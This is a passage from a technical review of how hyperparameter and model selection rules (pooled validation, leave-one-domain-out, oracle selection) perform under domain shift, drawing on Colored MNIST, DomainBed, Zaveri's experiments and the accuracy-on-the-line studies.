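When the 90% domain is the test domain, LODO trains one model on the 80% domain alone, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, and scores it on the 10% domain. If the model has learned colour, it scores 10%. The other model trains on the 10% domain, learns the reverse rule, and scores 20% on the 80% domain, so the average is 15%. A setting that learns nothing scores about 50%, so LODO selects it, and the final model also performs at chance. The same happens when the 80% domain is the test domain. When the 10% domain is the test domain, colour is the better predictor in both training domains. Settings that learn colour then average 85%,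 and LODO wrongly selects them, as pooled validation does.

Shape is the better predictor because the relationship between colour and label differs between the two training domains, and LODO removes that difference by training on one domain at a time. This is an extreme case of Zaveri's warning that LODO tunes for a narrower training set than the final model will have. With more training domains, each LODO run could still include domains in which the relationship differs.

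A held-out domain also has to differ from the training domains in the right way. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) compared ERM and IRM on three Colored MNIST domains, holding out each in turn. ERM was more accurate on every held-out domain, but IRM had higher worst-domain accuracy (the lowest accuracy over all the domains a model might be tested on).

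Another experiment used two training domains, where colour predicted the label correctly for 100% and 90% of images, and a validation domain where it did so for 80%. Strengthening the IRM penalty raised worst-domain accuracy but lowered validation accuracy. When colour predicted the label correctly for 70% of validation images, choosing by validation accuracy selected a weak penalty, and the resulting model's worst-domain accuracy was below chance.

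Ye and colleagues compare this to recognising cows from photographs taken in grassland, woods and forest. A model that relies on green backgrounds would do well in all three, so holding out any one of them would not expose the problem, but testing on a photograph of a cow in a desert would.

### The divergence bound on this dataset

Colored MNIST is simple enough that we can work out the terms of the bound from the previous section. We take the 10% domain as the test domain and treat the pool as a single training domain.

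The joint error λ is 0.5, because the shape model has the lowest total error, 0.25 in the pool plus 0.25 in the test domain. The shape and colour models disagree on 32.5% of images in the pool and 70% in the test domain, so half the divergence is at least 0.375. The upper bound on test error is at least 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025 for the colour model and 1.125 for the shape model. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound gives no information about either model.

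More than half of the 0.875 added to the training error comes from λ, which here consists entirely of label noise that is the same in every domain and unrelated to the shift. The same calculation adds at least 0.725 when the 90% domain is the test domain and at least 0.65 when the 80% domain is. The limit on selection regret is twice this amount, which is above 1 in all three cases, so a developer could not have used the bound to predict which of the three tasks would go wrong.

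### Adding a domain where colour is reversed

If the problem is that colour predicts the label in a similar way in all the training domains, adding a domain where it doesn't should help. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) tested this in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* by adding a fourth domain. Colour matched the label for 70% of the new images in one version and 20% in the other. They used oracle selection in both so that the selection rule wouldn't affect the comparison.

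On the 10% domain, ERM scored 26.5% without an extra domain. Adding the 70% domain lowered its score to 16.3%, while adding the 20% domain, which contradicted the colour rule, raised it to 52.6%. Group DRO improved with either addition, from 26.0% to 36.4% with the 70% domain and to 71.4% with the 20% domain.

These experiments did not test pooled validation, but the idealised models show what it would choose. With the 70% domain added, the colour model scores 80% on the pool and still beats the shape model. With the 20% domain added, it scores 63.3% and pooled validation picks the shape model, so one contradictory domain out of three is enough to correct the choice.

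Salaudeen and Jkoyejo also propose a training method, TCRI, with its own selection rule. TCRI learns one set of features meant to hold in every domain and another specific to each domain, and it tries to make the two sets independent among images with the same label. The rule selects the model with the least measured dependence between the two sets on held-out training-domain data. The better of two versions scored 54.7% on the 90% domain, 60.1% on the 80% domain and 53.0% on the 10% domain. These scores avoid the collapse to 10% but are all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the comparison changes both the training method and the selection rule, the gain may not come from the rule.

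They built a similar test from PACS, in which the task was to classify images as urban (such as houses and guitars) or non-urban (such as giraffes). In one domain, all the urban images were cartoons and all the non-urban ones were paintings. A second domain reversed this, and the third contained photographs. With the first domain as the test domain, IRM scored 30.3% when the model was selected by validation accuracy and 62.8% under oracle selection. One version of TCRI also scored 62.8%, and both results had a standard error of only 0.1 points. Such close agreement suggests that each model gave nearly every image the same single label. If so, even the best available model had learned nothing useful, and the one selected by validation accuracy was much worse.

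### Label noise that the model memorises

In Colored MNIST, label noise misleads validation by making shape a less accurate predictor of the label than colour. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a second way, which depends on the model memorising the wrong labels.

In one experiment, networks of different widths were trained on a variant of Colored MNIST until they made no errors on the training data, including the mislabelled images. With little label noise, networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the shifted test data. With more noise, the relation reversed, so the network with the best validation score would tend to be among the worst in the test domain.

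Their explanation is that a network cannot use the digit's shape to fit a wrong label, so it has to use irrelevant details of the image. This may do little harm in the familiar domains, but it makes the network vulnerable to any shift that changes those details.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, which add up weighted features and choose a label by the sign of the total. Suppose a model uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift pushes these features against the model's weights by a weighted average of at least γ, with independent random variation of scale σ in each. If an input's original total is positive and at most C, where C is less than kτγ, the shift reverses its label with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

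Γ = (kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)

For example, if a model has 100 irrelevant features with a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the total falls by 2.5 on average. With σ = 0.5, an input whose total was at most 1 changes label with probability at least 98.9%. Memorising more wrong labels tends to increase both the number of irrelevant features and their weights. In simulations with 20% label noise, larger training sets therefore raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

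However, these simulations used a shift designed to hurt each trained model by moving every irrelevant feature against that model's weight on it. When the shift was nearly at right angles to the weights, the positive relation returned. Real shifts are not designed around a particular model's weights, so the simulations show that memorisation can break the relation, not that it usually does.

Sanyal and colleagues tested a case closer to practice, in which networks identified what a location is used for from satellite images. In 90% of the training images, the label was one paired with that region of the world. They gave each training image a 50% chance of a noisy label and trained about 400 networks with different architectures, widths, learning rates and regularization. Among networks that fitted every training label, accuracy on familiar data was negatively correlated with accuracy on later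 images. Without the label noise, the correlation was positive.

The correlation was also positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fit all the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller width. The usefulness of validation can therefore depend on which candidates are in the pool. Noise alone was not enough to reverse the ranking, since the correlation was close to zero when the link between region and label was removed but the noise was kept.

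### A new colour instead of a reversed one

In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The training digits were red or blue, the validation digits purple and the test digits green. Colour depended only on the domain, so it gave no clue to the label. The difficulty was that green digits appeared only in the test set.

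One experiment used contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. A simple classifier then learned the task from 69 labelled digits. The experiment tested two versions of a new method with 40 hyperparameter settings each, and chose the setting for each version that had the highest accuracy on purple digits. The chosen settings scored 80.7% and 81.9% on green digits, while the best settings scored 88.3% and 88.1%. Nine settings of the first version and eight of the second scored higher on green digits than the one chosen.

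Purple was a separate domain, so this was not pooled validation. But their tables also give each setting's accuracy on held-out red and blue digits, which is close to what pooled validation would measure. Choosing by that score would have given 83.7% for the first version and the same 81.9% for the second. A separate validation domain was therefore no better than pooled data here, perhaps because purple mixes red and blue and reveals little about green.

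Settings with similar accuracy on red and blue digits still differed widely on green ones. For the first version, 20 settings scored between 90.7% and 94.9% on red and blue digits, but between 69.2% and 88.3% on green ones. The Spearman correlation between the two accuracies is about 0.5 for these settings. For the second version, it is only about 0.15 for the 23 settings that scored above 90% on red and blue digits. Both correlations are lower because the poor settings are left out.

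The same score was much better at ranking training methods. Lewis and colleagues compared seven methods, and the correlation between the methods' accuracies on familiar colours and on green is 0.93. A method that randomly changed the digits' colours during training was the most accurate on both, with 97.6% on red and blue and 97.8% on green. Lewis and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because the method uses knowledge of how the domains differ. A developer who included it among the candidates would still have chosen it by pooled validation alone.

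### What the failure depends on

The 65-point loss on Colored MNIST depends on a few numbers that the dataset's designers chose. The table varies them one at a time, again using the idealised shape and colour models and the 10% domain as the test domain, except in the last row.

| Dataset | Colour model, pool | Shape model, pool | Choice | Points lost on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 85% | 75% | Colour | 65 |
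| 10% label noise instead of 25% | 85% | 90% | Shape | 0 |
| Extra training domain, colour right 70% of the time | 80% | 75% | Colour | 65 |
| Extra training domain, colour right 20% of the time | 63.3% | 75% | Shape | 0 |
| Colour right 70% of the time in the test domain | 85% | 75% | Colour | 5 |

Pooled validation makes a large mistake here only if the spurious feature predicts the label better than the reliable one across the pool, then does much worse in the test domain. A spurious feature that is merely present, or that becomes somewhat less useful, causes little or no loss.

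These experiments cannot show how common such conditions are, because the experimenters created the conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that most domain generalization datasets are realistic, and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. In the earlier work that Sanyal and colleagues review, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data in most natural datasets, but not all.

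## Benchmark experiments that compare selection rules

Constructed datasets show that pooled validation can fail badly, but they don't show how often it fails on ordinary data. To find out, an experimenter can train many candidates, apply several selection rules, and compare how well the chosen models do in the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this with DomainBed. They trained 58,000 models with 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and applied pooled validation, LODO and oracle selection.

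### DomainBed's results by dataset

Two of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST has six domains, each with the digits turned by a different angle. The other datasets are PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, which has 586,575 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. Each domain served in turn as the test domain. Outside the digit datasets, every model started from a ResNet-50 network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

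For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the random search. Oracle selection used 20% of the test domain to choose a model and the other 80% to measure its accuracy, so the accuracy was not inflated by testing on images used for selection.

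The table shows ERM's test-domain accuracy under each rule. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Pooled | LODO | Oracle | Pooled minus LODO | Oracle minus pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
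| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 41.4% | 53.0% | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 40.6% | 41.3% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita account for about 90% of the oracle's average lead over pooled validation. On the other five datasets the lead averages 0.3 points, and on four of them it is less than half a point. The lead can be negative because the oracle uses only the last checkpoint of each run, while pooled validation can use an earlier one. On OfficeHome, pooled validation did better than the oracle for 10 of the 14 algorithms, though mostly by small margins.

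On PACS, the oracle beats pooled validation by 3.4 points when the test domain is sketches, the most abstract style. Its lead is 1.8 points for art paintings and 0.5 for cartoons, but pooled validation is a point ahead for photographs.

TerraIncognita is the only natural-image dataset on which better selection would have helped a lot. The oracle beat pooled validation there for all 14 algorithms, by 2.9 to 9.8 points. For ERM, the largest gap was at one camera location, where pooled validation averaged 49.8% (standard error 4.4 points) and the oracle averaged 59.4% (standard error 0.9 points). Each of the three searches therefore seems to have produced a good model for that location, but pooled validation did not reliably select it.

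Colored MNIST also accounts for most of LODO's average deficit, for the reasons given earlier. On the five datasets of natural images, ERM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower on average with LODO than with pooled validation. Across all 14 algorithms, accuracy with pooled validation was higher than with LODO by an average of 2.6 points on TerraIncognita, 2.5 on PACS, 1.1 on OfficeHome, 0.4 on VLCS and 0.2 on DomainNet. On PACS, it was higher for every algorithm.

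The TerraIncognita figure is less certain than the PACS one. About four fifths of ERM's accuracy loss on TerraIncognita comes from one camera location, where LODO averaged 34.4% with a standard error of 5.6 points. LODO also beat pooled validation for three of the 14 algorithms on this dataset.

### A larger search

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran ERM on PACS with 100 random settings instead of 20.

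| Rule | 20 settings | 100 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| LODO | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Oracle | 86.7% | 88.0% |

They conclude that searching beyond 20 settings does not improve results significantly. That holds for pooled validation, but the oracle's accuracy rose by 1.3 points and its lead grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points, which suggests that the larger search produced better models that pooled validation did not select. LODO's deficit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8, so its loss on PACS may be partly due to the small number of settings. These changes are about a point on one dataset, and chance could explain some of them.

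### How the selection rule affects comparisons between algorithms

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that beating LODO does not make pooled validation the right way to tune hyperparameters. They take the oracle's higher accuracy as a sign that better rules may exist. The oracle's average lead is 2.1 points, but nobody knows how much of that a rule could recover without test-domain data.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that anyone who proposes a domain generalization algorithm also specify how to select its models, because an algorithm without a selection method is incomplete. It also recommends that researchers who report oracle results label them as such and state how they limited access to the test domain.

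When DomainBed used pooled validation for every algorithm, only four of the 13 alternatives to ERM had a higher average accuracy than ERM. The best of them, CORAL, led by 0.9 points. CORAL trains a network so that its features have similar means and covariances in every training domain. If a researcher had used oracle selection for the alternatives and pooled validation for ERM, all 13 would have appeared to beat ERM.

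Under LODO selection, CORAL averaged 65.0%, 1.8 points above ERM, although the paper states that no algorithm beat ERM by more than a point on average under any of the three rules. Its table supports that claim for the other two rules, pooled validation and oracle selection. How an algorithm compares with ERM therefore depends partly on the selection rule.

### A score that rewards the worst domain

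DomainBed tested the simplest form of LODO, which averages the accuracies on the held-out domains. In two studies, Zaveri tried scores that also reward consistency across domains.

The earlier study used PACS and 8,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, each labelled positive or negative. Its score for a setting was halfway between the mean and the minimum of the three held-out accuracies, so accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% would give a score of 65%. Zaveri compared this score with pooled validation under two search methods, random search and particle swarm optimization, in which a group of ten settings moves towards the best ones found so far. Each search tried 100 settings, and Zaveri ran the whole experiment ten times.

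With particle swarm optimization, the new score lowered test-domain accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by 0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). With random search, accuracy also fell on both datasets. The PACS result is inconclusive. The loss on the reviews was small but fairly consistent: accuracy fell in nine of the ten repetitions with particle swarm optimization.

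Particle swarm optimization found settings with higher validation scores than random search did, whichever score it maximised, so a poor search is an unlikely explanation for these results. After seeing the results, Zaveri tried giving the mean three times the weight of the minimum. Accuracy on PACS was then 0.31 points higher than with pooled validation, but only four of the ten repetitions improved, and accuracy on the reviews was 0.41 points lower.

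The new score estimated test-domain accuracy better than pooled validation did, but it did not lead to better settings on PACS with particle swarm optimization. There, the settings chosen by pooled validation had an average validation score of 94.4% and a test-domain accuracy of 73.5%, a difference of about 21 points. The settings chosen with the new score had an average score of 65.6% and a test-domain accuracy of 73.4%, a difference of about 8 points.

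### A rule fixed before the test

A researcher who designs a selection rule after seeing test-domain results may fit it to those particular datasets. In the second study, Zaveri therefore designed a rule on two benchmarks and tested it on two others. For each of the eight test domains in VLCS and OfficeHome, he trained models with 64 hyperparameter settings and evaluated them all in that domain. He used these results to design the following rule.

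1. Rank the 64 settings by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, measure accuracy on every training domain with that domain left out of training.
3. Choose the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation.

In the last step, a setting with three held-out accuracies of 70% scores 70. A setting with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 61% has a higher mean, 72%, but its standard deviation is 8 points, so it scores 64.

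Zaveri finalized this rule before training any model on the other two benchmarks, TerraIncognita and SVIRO. SVIRO contains computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models. For each test domain, he trained five models with the setting chosen by the new rule and five with the setting chosen by pooled validation, then compared the average balanced accuracy of the two groups.

| Benchmark | Test domains | Mean change (points) | Wins | Losses |
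|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined result runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the experiment does not establish that either rule is better or that the two are equivalent. A gain of nearly a point remains possible. The sign of the result also depends on the weighting, because counting all 14 test domains equally gives −0.05 points.

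All 14 settings chosen by the new rule had a better LODO score than pooled validation's choice, but only five did better in the test domain. The changes there ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car model. The rule required 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 that pooled validation needed.

These models were trained for only 200 updates, with most of the network frozen. On TerraIncognita, their balanced accuracy was between 20% and 31%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. That comparison is therefore between weak models, and longer training might change which selection rule does better.

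Zaveri then broke down the results by how pooled validation had ranked the setting the new rule chose. The rule won five times and lost three when that setting ranked between second and eighth, but lost all six times when it ranked between ninth and sixteenth. Even so, keeping only the best eight settings in the first step did not improve the rule. In a later comparison of ten rules across all four benchmarks, that version was 0.37 points worse than pooled validation, while the original version with a shortlist of 16 was 0.09 points better. The smaller shortlist changed the rule's choices in some domains, and the new choices were not better on average.

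None of the nine alternatives in that comparison met the criteria Zaveri had set for further testing. He also tried choosing the best rule on three benchmarks and applying it to the fourth. On average, this approach did 0.43 points worse than using pooled validation throughout, mainly because of a loss of 1.9 points on VLCS. All four benchmarks had already influenced the investigation by then, so this result is weaker evidence than the test with the fixed rule.

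### High rank correlation with remaining regret

Zaveri measured all 64 settings in the test domains of VLCS and OfficeHome, so the results give both the rank transfer and the selection regret of each score. The table lists each score's average Spearman correlation with test-domain accuracy, and its average regret over the eight test domains.

| Validation score | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, OfficeHome | Average correlation | Regret (points) |
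|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.874 | 0.94 |
| LODO mean | 0.668 | 0.980 | 0.824 | 2.06 |
| LODO mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 0.747 | 1.16 |

Pooled validation ranked the settings well overall but still chose models almost a percentage point less accurate than the best available. The correlation was probably high largely because the settings varied so widely. The highest learning rate was about 300 times the lowest, and every model trained for only 200 updates, so some settings were bound to do poorly in both known and unseen domains. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found near-zero correlations among closely matched checkpoints.

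For the LODO scores, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the average correlation from 0.824 to 0.747 but nearly halved the regret. A developer who used correlation to choose between these two scores would therefore have picked the one that lost more accuracy.

Pooled validation's regret is modest compared with that of a careless choice. In the eight test domains, the median setting was between 2.8 and 9.5 points less accurate than the best. The measured regret is also probably too high, because each test accuracy averages only two training runs, and the highest of 64 noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

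### Why LODO may lose

Leaving out a whole domain gave poor results, even though it resembles the real task more closely than pooled validation does. Zaveri suggests several explanations but did not test them separately.

Each leave-one-domain-out (LODO) run trains on fewer domains than the final model. In a benchmark with four domains, it trains on two instead of three. The number of training domains can greatly affect accuracy. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) used ERM to diagnose motor faults at four operating speeds. Average accuracy at an unseen speed was 42.6% when they trained on one speed and 69.9% when they trained on the other three. However, lower accuracy does not by itself change how the settings rank.

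The benchmark results only partly fit this explanation. LODO lost very little on DomainNet, where each run kept four of the five training domains, and much more on PACS, where each run kept two of three. But it also lost little on VLCS, which has as few domains as PACS. On SVIRO, each run kept eight of nine training domains, and the fixed rule still lost in seven of the ten test domains.

Another possible cause is noise. When Zaveri retrained the same setting with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its test-domain accuracy was typically 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. LODO scores are also accuracies on unfamiliar domains, so they may vary as much. If three independent accuracies each have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, their average still has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which can exceed the differences between the leading candidates. Zaveri averaged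 over three seeds to reduce this noise, but a score that uses the minimum or the standard deviation can still be sensitive to one unlucky result.

Another disadvantage of LODO in DomainBed is that it cannot detect a failure in the final training run, because it scores other models trained with the same hyperparameters. Pooled validation scores the model that is then tested, so it can reject a failed run. This may explain why MMD's accuracy on OfficeHome, with pictures of products as the test domain, was 74.3% with pooled validation but 50.2% with LODO. The LODO result had a standard error of 19.9 points over three repetitions, which means that at least one of the final models did very badly.

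Finally, the training domains may not differ from each other in the same way that they differ from the test domain. The correlations for VLCS and OfficeHome are consistent with this. Zaveri used the same 64 settings and the same network for both, but the LODO mean ranked the settings better than pooled validation on OfficeHome and worse on VLCS. Before choosing LODO, a developer would need to know which method ranks settings better for the test domain, and may not be able to tell from the training domains alone.

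### Unseen combinations and the choice of checkpoint

In a related experiment, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit from validating on unfamiliar data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* studied whether image models recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. The test images contained only combinations missing from the training data.

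They trained more than 3,600 models and compared ways of deciding which checkpoint of each run to keep. These included accuracy on an ordinary validation set, a random 10% of the training data, which is close to pooled validation, and accuracy on images of a combination left out of training. They compared the test accuracy of each chosen checkpoint with the highest test accuracy the model reached during training. On average, checkpoints chosen with the ordinary validation set fell 9.26 points short, and those chosen with the left-out combination fell 9.97 points short. Choosing by a weighted mix of the two scores did no better than using the ordinary set alone.

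The 0.71-point difference is small, and the unfamiliar validation data covered only one combination, so a broader set might have done better. The shortfall of more than 9 points is the larger problem, and Camposampiero and colleagues take it as a sign that a better selection score could bring significant gains. But their oracle picks the highest point of a fluctuating curve, and some of those peaks may be due to chance, which no validation score could predict.

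This is also a different kind of regret from DomainBed's 2.1-point gap, which excludes any accuracy lost by choosing a suboptimal checkpoint. That loss is unknown for DomainBed's datasets and may be smaller than in the experiments with attribute combinations.

### Test data that influences the search

Benchmark results are evidence about unseen domains only if the test domain did not influence the choice of model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies several ways that influence can occur. The most direct is undisclosed oracle selection. A less visible way is through the range of settings searched, which DomainBed lets researchers change, for instance to save computing time. If someone narrows a range after seeing which settings did well in the test domain, every candidate benefits from that knowledge, even if pooled validation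 is then used to choose among them.

Yu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy oracle selection could add. They split the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They did the same with NICO++, a set of 88,866 photographs of objects in six kinds of surroundings, such as grass or water. They compared the setting chosen by pooled validation with the one that did best on the test images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the oracle gained over pooled validation, both with a separate setting for each test domain and with one setting for all three.

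| Test domains | One at a time | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The lead shrinks because a setting that happens to suit one test domain may not suit the others, so Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several domains. Their figures also give pooled validation's regret on these two datasets, and are consistent with DomainBed's finding that this regret is often small on natural images. The possible advantage from oracle selection is still as large as many claimed improvements over ERM.

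The choice of search range can matter far more than the selection rule. In DomainBed, MMD averaged 23.4% on DomainNet with pooled validation, 23.4% with LODO and 23.5% with the oracle, while ERM averaged about 41%. No rule could help because the search had produced hardly any better models. Yu and colleagues found that the training loss did not fall with the original range of 0.1 to 10 for one of MMD's hyperparameters. They changed the range to 0.01 to 1, and MMD then scored 39.3%, the same as ERM. They also trained for longer and started from a different pretrained network, so the new range may not account for the whole improvement. They based the change on the training data alone, which is legitimate, but readers could not distinguish it in the published protocol from a change made to raise test accuracy.

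Pretraining can also give a model information about the test domain. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, has already been trained on images much like those in some test domains. On OfficeHome, Yu and colleagues got 67.9% accuracy by training only the last layer of such a network and 65.5% by training all of it. Much of the accuracy on this benchmark therefore seems to come from the pretrained network rather than the training domains. A selection rule that does well on OfficeHome may do worse on images unlike those used in pretraining, such as medical scans.

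### What benchmark averages cannot show

An average over benchmarks is a poor guide to any one deployment. DomainBed's average weights its seven datasets equally, so Colored MNIST, which its designers built to mislead, counts as much as DomainNet. A developer with a new camera site or hospital needs to know which dataset the new domain resembles, and cannot learn this from a 2.1-point gap in the average. Some of the tasks are also artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label some.

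Rankings of training methods also depend on the task. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on video, sound, text and machine vibrations, using pooled validation throughout. The method MBCD had the highest accuracy of nine methods at recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens from video and sound, but the lowest at diagnosing motor faults. On another set of videos, the top three methods averaged 70.95%, 70.81% and 70.17%, with standard deviations of about a point across random seeds, so their order could easily be due to chance.

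Averaging over seeds can also hide how unpredictable a single choice is. In Zaveri's test of the fixed rule, the rule's choice did better than pooled validation's with some seeds and worse with others in 11 of the 14 test domains. A developer who trains the final model only once could therefore get the worse result even with the setting that is better on average.

Most published tables give test accuracy only for the selected models. Comparing it with an oracle result shows roughly how much accuracy a rule lost, but not how well the rule ranked the candidates. Even Zaveri measured all 64 settings in only eight of the 22 test domains. On TerraIncognita and SVIRO, he tested only settings that some rule had chosen. One could infer little about the whole pool from a correlation among those settings, because the rules had already removed most of the weak candidates.

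## Correlations between familiar-domain and shifted-domain accuracy across many models

Some researchers test all their trained models on both familiar and shifted data and examine how the two accuracies are related. *In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is measured on fresh data from the training distribution, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is measured on data from a different one. When the training distribution is a pool of several domains, pooled validation estimates ID accuracy. If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy across all the models a developer might train, the model with the highest validation score is also the best for the new domain.

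### Fitting a line on probit axes

The best evidence that the two accuracies rise together comes from *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and followed three steps for each pair of familiar and shifted datasets.

1. Train many models on the familiar data, varying the architecture, training algorithm, random seed and amount of training data.
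2. Measure each model's accuracy on one test set from the familiar distribution and another from the shifted one.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.

Both axes use the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches accuracies near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to 64%. On ordinary axes, a straight trend could only hold over a limited range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues found much straighter trends on the probit scale.

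The fitted line has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The probit of an accuracy rises with the accuracy, so models that lie exactly on a line with a positive slope rank in the same order on ID and OOD data. The intercept b doesn't affect the order. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, ID accuracies of 90% and 95% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 78% and 87%.

### Where the line holds

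The table gives R² for most of the shifts on which Miller and colleagues found a clear trend. R² is the share of variation in OOD accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, FMoW satellite images, and iWildCam camera-trap photographs from around the world.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-creation of the dataset (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
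| CIFAR-10 | The same labels, images from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation of the dataset (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Computer-rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
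| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

The CIFAR-10 models included random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, which fell on the same line as neural networks. Miller and colleagues also varied the number of passes through the training data, the amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the full set), and the hyperparameters for model size, regularization and optimization. Each change moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99 in every case on CIFAR-10.2. They found the same pattern on CINIC-10, the fog images, the rendered objects and the satellite images. On these shifts, a choice of hyperparameters or checkpoint that raises the validation score should therefore raise OOD accuracy too.

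As Miller and colleagues point out, bounds like the divergence bound do not predict such a trend.

However, the highest R² values are weak evidence about new hospitals or camera sites. Several come from re-created datasets, whose makers tried to copy the original procedure, so there was little opportunity for a spurious feature's correlation with the label to reverse. Three of the shifts that Miller and colleagues examined come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts found in real applications. The models' accuracies fell close to a line for the satellite images, less close for the camera traps, and followed no reliable line for the third dataset, discussed below.

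On the camera traps, pretrained networks also followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. A developer comparing one of each could therefore choose the wrong model even if each lay exactly on its group's line. The trend was weaker on another version of the dataset, which split the images differently between training and ID test sets.

Even when R² is very high, the fitted line can put two similar models in the wrong order. Suppose that OOD accuracies centre on 90%, with two thirds of the models between 78% and 96%. With an R² of 0.99, a typical model near 90% would be about 0.9 points off the line. If the line predicts that one model will be a point better than another, and their deviations are independent and normally distributed, the other model scores higher about one time in five. With an R² of 0.881, as for the pretrained camera-trap networks, this happens about two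 times in five. Some of this scatter would be sampling noise in the OOD test set rather than real differences between models. But a nearly perfect line can still be of little help in choosing among the top few models, which is consistent with the regret that remained in Zaveri's experiments despite high rank correlations.

### Camelyon17 and underspecification

The third WILDS dataset is Camelyon17, which contains small images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue. The OOD test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and the shift is largely due to differences in how hospitals stain and scan slides.

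Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A developer choosing among models tied at 95% could have picked one that was 45 points less accurate at the new hospital than the best alternative. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten runs, so random variation between training runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suggest that the spread may arise partly because patches from the same slide or hospital are very similar.

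D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere. Using that data to choose between them is therefore close to arbitrary. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the wrong model clearly scores better on the validation data.

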